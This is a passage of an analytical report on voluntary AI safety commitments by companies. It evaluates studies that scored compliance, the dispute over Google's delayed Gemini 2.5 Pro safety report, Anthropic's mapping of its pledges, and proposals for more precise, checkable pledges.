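All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also promotes their products. They all earned another for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for every risk on the White House list, and only those two had an arrangement for sharing unpublished information with the government.

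No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues didn't give OpenAI the point because the fund was about AI's capabilities and not its nature or limitations. They did give Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it.

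Some of these judgments are hard to reconcile. Amazon provided AI services to firms working on drug development and energy use, but got no credit on great challenges because the services were commercial. Palantir did get credit for a partnership in which an energy company uses its software.

### Points for doing nothing

The 92% for marking AI-generated content is the study's most misleading figure. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to mark, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them all four points by default. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any item but covers only half the companies.

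Apple did have such models but showed no evidence of marking their output, so it scored zero on all four indicators. This put it four points behind a company that had nothing to mark. Apple would have come last even with those four points, which would have raised its score only to 27%.

The study gives two figures for model weight security, 17% and 23%, because it scores Palantir inconsistently. Its detailed scores give Palantir all three points by default because the company doesn't develop frontier models. But in the text, Wang and colleagues list Palantir among 11 companies that scored 0%, and say that no company got full marks. With Palantir's three points, the companies earned 11 of a possible 48, or 23%. Without them, they earned 8, or 17%. The conference version has 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results, so anyone quoting either figure should say whether it includes Palantir's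 points.

The same three points move Palantir's overall score from 37% to 47%. The lower figure describes Palantir's security better, because nobody found evidence of any, but neither is quite right. Leaving out indicators that don't apply would have been cleaner. Palantir would then have 7 points out of 23, or 30%, and the share of points that the 16 companies together earned would fall from 53% to about 50%.

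The conference paper also gives the mean as 54% in its abstract but 53.3% in its results. The second figure matches the mean of the 480 published scores. The longer version gives Microsoft 83% in its text and 73% in its table of scores. The table is the safer source because readers can check each entry against the reason given for it, but it includes one point for Scale AI that, according to the written reasons, the company did not earn.

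By contrast, the scoring of the item on rewarding outsiders is stricter than the promise. Companies could either start a new scheme or add AI systems to an existing bounty programme, but Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one kept its promise in full but scored 50%. This happened to Amazon, Google and Meta. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies showed that they had kept the promise, and the average score rises from 34% to 50%.

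A bounty is also only one sign of how a company treats people who report flaws. In February 2024 a researcher sent test reports to AI companies to see how they would respond, and gave Google and Nvidia full marks. Wang and colleagues gave Nvidia a zero on this item. Both results may be correct, since a company can answer reports well without paying for them.

### Whether signing early made a difference

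The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group's two extra months explain the gap, because both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off. They think it more likely that the first group's business already suited the commitments.

The gap is even wider between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that shares warnings about risks. Its six members, all of which signed in July, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seventh July signatory, Inflection AI, wasn't a member and scored 37%, below the average for the September group. This is only one company, but its score suggests that a company's size and type mattered more than when it signed.

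Part of the members' lead also comes from the scoring method. A company could meet two of the indicators on sharing information simply by belonging to the Forum, and those two indicators are together worth almost 7 percentage points.

### How often the two scorers agreed

The two researchers who scored independently gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but the percentage includes answers that matched by chance, which happens often when the only choices are yes and no.

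Cohen's kappa is a statistic that removes it. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases in which the scorers agreed and pₑ is the share in which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Working out pₑ requires knowing how often each scorer said yes. The study doesn't report this, so the calculation here rests on an assumption, that each of them said yes about half the time. The final scores make this plausible, since 256 of the 480 (53%) are positive. Two people who each say yes at random half the time will both say yes in a quarter of cases and both say no in another quarter, so pₑ is 0.5. Then

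κ = (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.51

Chance alone would have produced about 240 agreements. The scorers agreed on 123 more, out of a possible 240 more. Kappa isn't very sensitive to the assumption about how often the scorers said yes. If both had said yes only 40% of the time, kappa would be 0.49, and at 30% it would be 0.42.

By the usual rule of thumb, values between 0.41 and 0.60 count as moderate agreement, one step below substantial. The final scores are probably more reliable than this, because the whole team discussed every disagreement, but the scorers initially disagreed on an average of about seven of the 30 indicators per company. A different pair of scorers could easily have reversed OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, but could hardly have closed its 21-point lead over Apple.

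The ranking also depends on how much each item counts. Public reporting has seven indicators and bounties have two, so reporting has three and a half times the weight. If all eight items count equally, the mean falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google for third place.

### Scores for the other texts

Nobody has published a comparable study of the Hiroshima code or the Bletchley testing statement, which contain few promises to score. Scores do exist for the UK list and for the safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul.

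Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies in 2023, soon after the UK government released its list of nine processes. They broke the list into 42 practices and gave each company 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for "maybe" meeting it and 0 for failing. Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two people scored and checked each item. Anthropic came first with 82% of the 84 available points and Meta last with 48%.

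This was a rapid review, as its authors acknowledge, and giving half marks for ambiguous policies raised the percentages. A company whose policy was ambiguous on all 42 practices would have scored 50%, which is more than Meta got. The companies also hadn't promised to follow the list, so a low score means only that a company's policy differed from the government's idea of good practice.

Of the six companies, only Anthropic had already published a policy on responsible capability scaling, and the others lost points for not having one. Meta lost most of its points on securing model weights and preventing misuse, which are hard to do while releasing weights publicly. None of the six invited outsiders to assess its training data, and none had prepared for the worst cases of misuse, for example by planning to withdraw a model quickly. All six did safety research as the practice required, which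 Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the government had worded it too loosely.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* has the most detailed ratings of the Seoul frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, checked 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

These figures are much lower than the White House results, but they reflect a very different standard. SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it. The Seoul text does not include most of these criteria, so a company could publish everything it promised there and still score badly.

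They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose one framework scores 60% on audits and nothing on thresholds, and another does the reverse. Each averages 30%, but a company that copied the stronger part of each would score 60%. Across all 12 frameworks, this "peer ceiling" is 54%, three times the median. It is a fairer measure of how much companies are leaving undone, because at least one competitor has already accepted each commitment. The gap is widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the median is 20% and the ceiling is 75%.

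The Seoul text asks companies to define the risks they would find intolerable, but all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. Often this was because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The ratings cover only what the frameworks contain, so they don't measure whether companies follow them.

### Questionnaires and wider indices

In July 2024, a year after the first White House signing, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. Every company except Inflection AI replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders and public reporting. The magazine gave no scores and relied on short answers from the companies, which had an obvious interest in sounding diligent.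 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also described compliance as patchy after the first year.

Two regular indices cover some of the same conduct as the pledges but aren't tied to them. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their general safety practices, and an earlier edition used 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic ranked first of nine companies in the July 2026 edition. Because the index includes matters no pledge mentions, a poor grade isn't evidence of a broken promise.

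The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help run, uses 100 indicators to score what companies disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The share of companies that submitted their own reports fell from 74% to 30%, and Meta's score dropped by 29 points. Some of the fall in scores may come from changes in which companies and questions the index covers. Even so, the White House scores, which stop at the end of 2024, may no longer describe these companies.

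### Where the rankings agree

Six companies have scores for both the White House commitments and the UK list.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | UK list, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 74% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 82% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the UK list) | 77% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 75% |
| Amazon | 67% | 58% |
| Meta | 67% | 48% |

Both put the same four companies ahead of Amazon and Meta. The order within the top four differs, but the gaps in score are too small to mean much. Anthropic also comes first in the SaferAI ratings and the 2026 AI Safety Index.

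Transparency is the exception. Anthropic didn't submit a report to the 2025 index, so the researchers compiled one, and OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to sixth. A company can evidently publish a lot about its safety policies while disclosing much less about how it builds its models.

The agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence than it looks, because they aren't independent. Most of them draw on the same public documents, so a company whose large policy team writes thorough reports tends to do well in all of them, whatever its actual practices. The White House study also shares two of its four researchers with the Transparency Index and uses a method modelled on it. The rankings do support a rough division between the companies that document their safety work most fully and the rest.

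### Whether the pledges changed anything

None of these studies shows that a company did something because it had signed a pledge. The White House study scored companies once, 17 months after the first signing, and has no scores from before it. It also credits some conduct that predates the signing. The automated search covered what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. Salesforce got its point for protecting children because of a task force, which the study documents with a 2019 source.

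The study also has no comparison group, since all 16 companies had signed. If firms that never signed improved just as much over the same period, the commitments may have made no difference. Companies chose whether to sign, and those already doing most of what the pledge covered gave up the least by signing, so one would expect early signatories to score high even if the pledge had no effect.

A better design, which economists call difference-in-differences, would score signatories and similar non-signatories on the same indicators before and after the signing, and compare the changes. If signatories rose from 35% to 55% and the others from 20% to 32%, 12 of the signatories' 20 points probably reflect whatever was improving everyone's scores, which leaves 8 as the estimated effect of signing. This works only if the two groups would have improved equally without the pledge. Researchers could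 reconstruct the earlier scores from archived web pages, ideally without telling the scorers which pages came from before the signing.

Finding a comparison group would be difficult. Mistral and xAI never signed the White House commitments, but both started in 2023 and have almost no record from before then. Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute are older, but they work in other countries under other rules. Both also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, which leaves only ten months for a clean comparison. With so few companies, one unusual firm could change the result.

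Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing practices within the same company. For instance, the White House commitments cover marking AI-generated audio and images but not text, so researchers could test whether signatories improved faster at marking audio and images than at marking text. The comparison would still be imperfect because text is harder to watermark.

The most suggestive evidence so far is the rush to publish safety frameworks just before the Seoul deadline. Of the ten frameworks that signatories had published in final form when the Paris summit closed, five had appeared in the previous nine days. That cluster is hard to explain without the deadline. But it shows only that the pledge affected when companies published, and some might have published later anyway.

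Newer frameworks will be even harder to attribute to the Seoul commitments, because a company that publishes one now may be doing so to comply with California's law. For the period before the law, a budget request or meeting minutes citing the pledge as the reason for hiring a red team would be better evidence of its influence than any score, especially if the company had rejected the same request before signing.

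## Whether many pledges strengthened or weakened accountability

A company is accountable for a promise when outsiders know that it made the promise and what the promise requires, someone has the right to ask about it, and failure has a consequence. None of the four main pledges meets all of these conditions.

| Text | Known duty | Known holder | Someone entitled to ask | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
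| White House commitments | Yes, though often vague | 16 companies | Nobody named | None stated |
| Hiroshima code | Mostly advice | None at adoption; some organisations have reported since 2025 | The OECD collects answers but doesn't check them | None stated |
| Bletchley testing statement | Nothing definite for companies | Attendees, not signatories | Nobody named | None stated |
| Seoul commitments | Yes, including a framework by February 2025 | 20 companies | Nobody named | None stated |

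Adding more pledges of this kind doesn't fill the last two columns of the table, but it could make the duties better known or extend them to companies that the earlier pledges missed.

In international relations, a "regime complex" is a set of institutions that cover the same subject, with none ranking above the others. It lets willing countries move ahead without waiting for everyone else, but it also allows forum shopping, in which each party chooses the institution whose rules suit it best. The AI pledges have had both effects to some degree.

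### The case that more pledges helped

Repeating a commitment across several pledges can turn one government's request into a general expectation. Inflection AI made this argument in October 2023, when it welcomed the Hiroshima code and wrote that it would make commitments like the White House ones operate "not just in the US but globally". It also declared its support for each of the code's eleven actions, which it listed, and wrote that the code "commits us" to the highest standards. A company can therefore take on a duty through its own public statement, even when the text has no place to sign. But Inflection has never filed a report on how it applies the code, and nobody was responsible for asking it to.

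The Seoul round also brought in ten new companies, most of them based outside the United States, and added commitments such as setting risk thresholds and publishing a framework by a deadline.

A pledge can also prepare the way for law. Singer reports that the Chinese industry alliance's earlier recommendations and self-discipline pledge became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. California and the EU have since required safety frameworks by law. They might have done so without the Seoul text, but its signatories had already shown that companies could write them.

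Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, defends soft law more generally, arguing that self-regulation can't replace legislation but can usefully complement it, for instance where no law exists yet. That was largely the case in July 2023. The argument is weaker for a new pledge in 2026, when several laws cover the same subjects.

### The case that they diluted one another

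Floridi also gives the best-known account of how having many sets of principles can weaken accountability. He counted more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics from the previous two years and warned that they were creating a market of principles. In what he calls ethics shopping, an organisation picks or adapts principles to justify what it already does, instead of changing its behaviour to meet a public standard. Outsiders then find it hard to tell whether two companies follow the same principles, so they are less able to compare the companies and hold them to account.

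Floridi accepts that many of these documents differ more in vocabulary than in content, but he still sees a danger because loose, redundant wording lets each organisation choose its own interpretation. The AI pledges have a similar problem, since the same heading can introduce a firm promise in one text and a suggestion in another.

The comparison is imperfect because governments brokered the main pledges, and companies couldn't choose freely among 70 of them. Several leading developers accepted almost every pledge on offer. They had less need to look for one that suited them, but they could still choose which pledge to be judged by when someone complained.

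Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, proposes six minimum tests for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

1. Everyone with a stake takes part early and regularly.
2. An independent outside body can oversee it.
3. The organisation shows how and why it makes decisions.
4. It has a stable list of standards and can justify the selection.
5. It doesn't use ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights.
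6. It explains how the commitment relates to the law, including what happens if they conflict.

All four main pledges fail the second test. The White House text partly meets the sixth through its expiry clause. The number of pledges matters most for the fourth test. Governments issued four overlapping texts in ten months, so even a company that wanted a stable list had to choose among them.

Wagner also criticises plans for EU ethics guidelines, which he expected to become binding only if companies violated them often enough. The AI pledges share this problem. Broken promises may be the best argument for a law, but the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Bietti (2020), however, warns in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that attacks on companies' shallow use of ethics can turn into contempt for ethics itself. A pledge may be weak without being a deliberate attempt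 to avoid regulation.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, some companies and researchers complained about the practical effects of the commitments. Hersey reports that Sara Hooker of Cohere said her company's Seoul response focused on privacy, security, data and multilingual effects, while others concentrated on long-term risks, and that she wished policymakers luck in reconciling the responses. Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface objected to how often the phrases "we may decide" and "we aim to decide" appeared in the published frameworks.

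No single body is responsible for all the commitments, so each text depends on the continued interest of the governments behind it. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argues that Britain and the United States turned from AI safety towards security in 2025 and renamed their institutes accordingly. A newer text can also draw attention away from an older dispute. When journalists asked the UK government about the access that companies had supposedly promised at Bletchley, a spokesperson pointed to the new Seoul agreements.

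### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It advertised the model as ahead of its rivals by "meaningful margins" but published no report on its safety tests. By 3 April, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all its free users. That day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the omission to TechCrunch. She said that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already tested the model for safety. She also said Google would publish a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, when the model was ready for a full launch.

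The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with specific test results showing "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. A longer report followed in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

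Critics had begun to object within days. In late March, Transformer cited the wording of the White House and Seoul commitments to criticize Google. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) also cited the Hiroshima code. It quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who found such failures particularly disappointing because the companies had voluntarily promised the safety reports.

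PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, organised the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty parliamentarians had signed it when it appeared on 29 August, and the total later reached 63. The signatories included MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

| Critic, 2025 | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
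|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, March | Cited | – | Cited |
| Nolan and Kahn, April | Cited | Cited, as a pledge of October 2023 | Cited |
| Bankston, April | Cited | Cited, as a pledge of 2024 | – |
| Parliamentarians, August | – | – | Cited |
| PauseAI's protest page | Cited | Cited, as a pledge of 2025 | Cited |

The critics gave three dates for Google's acceptance of the Hiroshima code. PauseAI probably meant the report that Google filed with the OECD in 2025. The 2023 date may refer to companies' statements of support when the G7 adopted the code, and Bankston may have been thinking of the Seoul summit. TIME and Nolan also misdate that summit, which took place in May 2024, to February. These errors are small, but they show that even people who follow the subject closely had trouble establishing who had promised what, and when.

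In April, a Google spokesperson quoted by Fortune called the suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". In August, Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also acknowledged that it had given the UK institute the model only after the March release.

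### Whether Google broke a promise

Of the pledges, the White House commitments best support the complaint about the missing report. Google marketed Gemini 2.5 Pro as surpassing the existing frontier, so item 6 almost certainly required a report on it. The item sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it had kept the promise late. That defence fits the spirit of the commitment poorly, because the report is partly meant to describe tests of whether a model is fit to release, and Google had already released this one to everyone.

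The parliamentarians relied mainly on paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, under which companies explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* says that Google violated only the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, but explicitly violated paragraph VIII by not disclosing whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked.

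The first judgment is fair, because paragraph I requires an assessment, not a published report, and Google said it had tested the model internally before release. The second is arguable. Google left the question about the UK institute unanswered for months, but paragraph VIII has no deadline and doesn't clearly require an answer for each model. The letter also understates what Google had published, mentioning only a "minimal" model card a month after release, although the longer document of 28 April was already public. The complaint that Google hadn't identified the outside testers was still correct.

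Having several pledges helped the critics in one way, because the White House text listed what a report should contain and the Seoul text added the question of outside testers. Neither text alone covers both points as clearly. But the division also meant that the British parliamentarians' letter relied on the text less suited to its main complaint. They had an obvious reason to cite Seoul, since their government had co-hosted the summit. However, the White House text made the firmer promise of a report on each model, and the administration that had obtained it was no longer in office.

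Google published its first Hiroshima report in April 2025, so it received credit under that pledge while facing criticism under the others. A report on a company's general practices is useful, but it can't replace test results for a model that people are already using.

Nobody had the authority to demand an answer or penalise Google for a poor one. The clearest result of the letter was that Google identified some of its testers, five months after the release. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that his group had chosen Google because DeepMind's London headquarters was close by. Other signatories had similar gaps. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Nolan notes that OpenAI also declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

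On this evidence, accountability suffered more because the pledges set no deadline and gave no one the right to an answer than because they overlapped. A single pledge with those two terms would have helped critics more than three without them.

### Anthropic's map of its own pledges

Google's critics had to work out which promise applied to which action. Anthropic has done part of this work for its own pledges. *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024) reports that the company launched a page in November 2024 listing 72 promises it had made over the previous 16 months.

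Anthropic arranged its page on voluntary commitments by subject, such as risk assessment or security, and ended each entry with a list of "related commitments". The November 2024 version covered eight pledges, including smaller ones on elections and child safety. Anthropic explained that it had found "considerable overlap in their core requirements". The company keeps archived versions, so outsiders can see what it has changed. The page improves accountability because an outsider checking Anthropic against the Seoul commitments can start there instead of searching hundreds of documents.

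Anthropic's page links its practices to whole pledges rather than particular clauses, so it is less precise than it looks. In both the 2024 and July 2026 versions, the entry that includes bug bounties cites the Hiroshima code but not the White House or Seoul texts, even though the Hiroshima code has the weakest clause on such schemes. Someone using these labels would conclude that the bounties went beyond anything Anthropic had promised.

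Neither version includes the 2023 White House commitments in its "related commitments" lists, although the 2024 version includes them in its closing list of pledges. In March 2025 a watchdog, the Midas Project, reported that Anthropic had removed these commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them, and the August 2025 version of its mapping page listed them.

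The same page can also serve several pledges. The first question in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is how the company defines and classifies risks, and Anthropic answers by referring readers to the page's section on risk identification. This saves work and keeps the company's accounts consistent. But in both the 2024 and 2026 versions of the page, Anthropic labels that section as relevant only to the Seoul commitments, so a reader looking for evidence on the Hiroshima code would skip it.

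A company also has little reason to list its own shortfalls. The July 2026 entry on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy cites the Seoul commitments and describes the February revision as reflecting the company's current understanding of AI. It doesn't discuss whether the revised policy still fits the Seoul promise to stop. A more useful map would have a row for each clause, with the evidence, the date and a note where the company falls short. An outside body could then check the rows, and other companies could use the same format.

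### What companies promised at New Delhi

The Indian government announced the next round of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Leading AI companies endorsed them, according to Fortune (2026). IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the Indian participants.

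Under the first of the two commitments, companies publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their AI systems. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* explains that this should help governments understand AI's effects on jobs, skills, productivity and the economy. The second is about testing how well models work in different languages and cultural settings. Companies can choose their own tools and testing methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

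These "safety commitments", as Fortune calls them, mostly address subjects other than safety. They set no thresholds for severe risks and no new deadline for the Seoul signatories that still owed a safety framework. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summits' focus as broadening from the existential risks discussed at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact at New Delhi.

The second commitment is connected to the earlier texts, because testing in more languages could reveal limitations that White House signatories should report and safeguards that fail outside English. The New Delhi commitments therefore addressed a gap that matters to far more people than the details of a risk threshold, but they did nothing to complete the work the companies had started at Seoul.

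Anthropic's page also shows how easily a company can fit existing work to a new pledge. Its main entry under the New Delhi commitments is the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations to study how people use AI. Anthropic launched the index in February 2025, a year before the summit. This resembles the first half of Floridi's definition, in which an organisation matches a standard to what it already does. It isn't necessarily ethics shopping, because the index is the kind of evidence the pledge covers and Anthropic has kept publishing it. But the index can't show that the pledge changed anything at Anthropic. A better test would be whether companies that had never published such data started after the summit.

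### Proposals for better pledges

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be targeted at particular kinds of company, precise, and open to public verification. A precise commitment states its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They suggest that six months after signing, companies publish a report on what they did about each commitment, and in particular whether they acted differently because of it. For the first seven White House signatories, that report would have been due in January 2024.

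They note that the White House's September 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse already follow some of this advice. For instance, the data supplier Common Crawl made promises only about datasets.

The parliamentarians' letter contains similar ideas. It asks Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model along with the dates of their work. A future pledge could combine these requests in one sentence:

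> On the day a new model becomes available to the public, the company will publish its safety test results and name each outside tester, with the dates each had access.

Under this wording, Google would have broken its commitment on 25 March 2025, whether or not it called the release experimental. Anyone could have checked by looking for the report. The wording would need an exception for testers whose identity is sensitive, and there would still be no penalty for breaking it. Soder argued in Paris that governments should also consider putting such commitments into law.

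The main objection is that stricter terms would attract fewer companies. The Chinese commitments give this some support, since they have no red lines and most of their signatories never signed the Seoul text. But Singer's account suggests that those companies may have stayed out for other reasons. The Seoul text was also more demanding than the White House one in several respects and still attracted more signatories.

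A long list of signatories is less useful if many of them don't keep their commitments. By late 2025, only six of the 20 Seoul signatories had a framework with thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. A stricter text might have attracted only those six, but outsiders would have known what each had accepted. However, governments would have had fewer commitments to hold the other 14 to, and would have lost the promise of a framework, which some of the 14 kept.

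A pledge can be precise without being demanding. A promise to publish a safety report within 30 days of release is easy to check, and Google's first model card would have met that deadline. Governments could start with modest deadlines like this and tighten them later. Some companies would probably still prefer vague wording, because it leaves them room to argue that they have kept their word.
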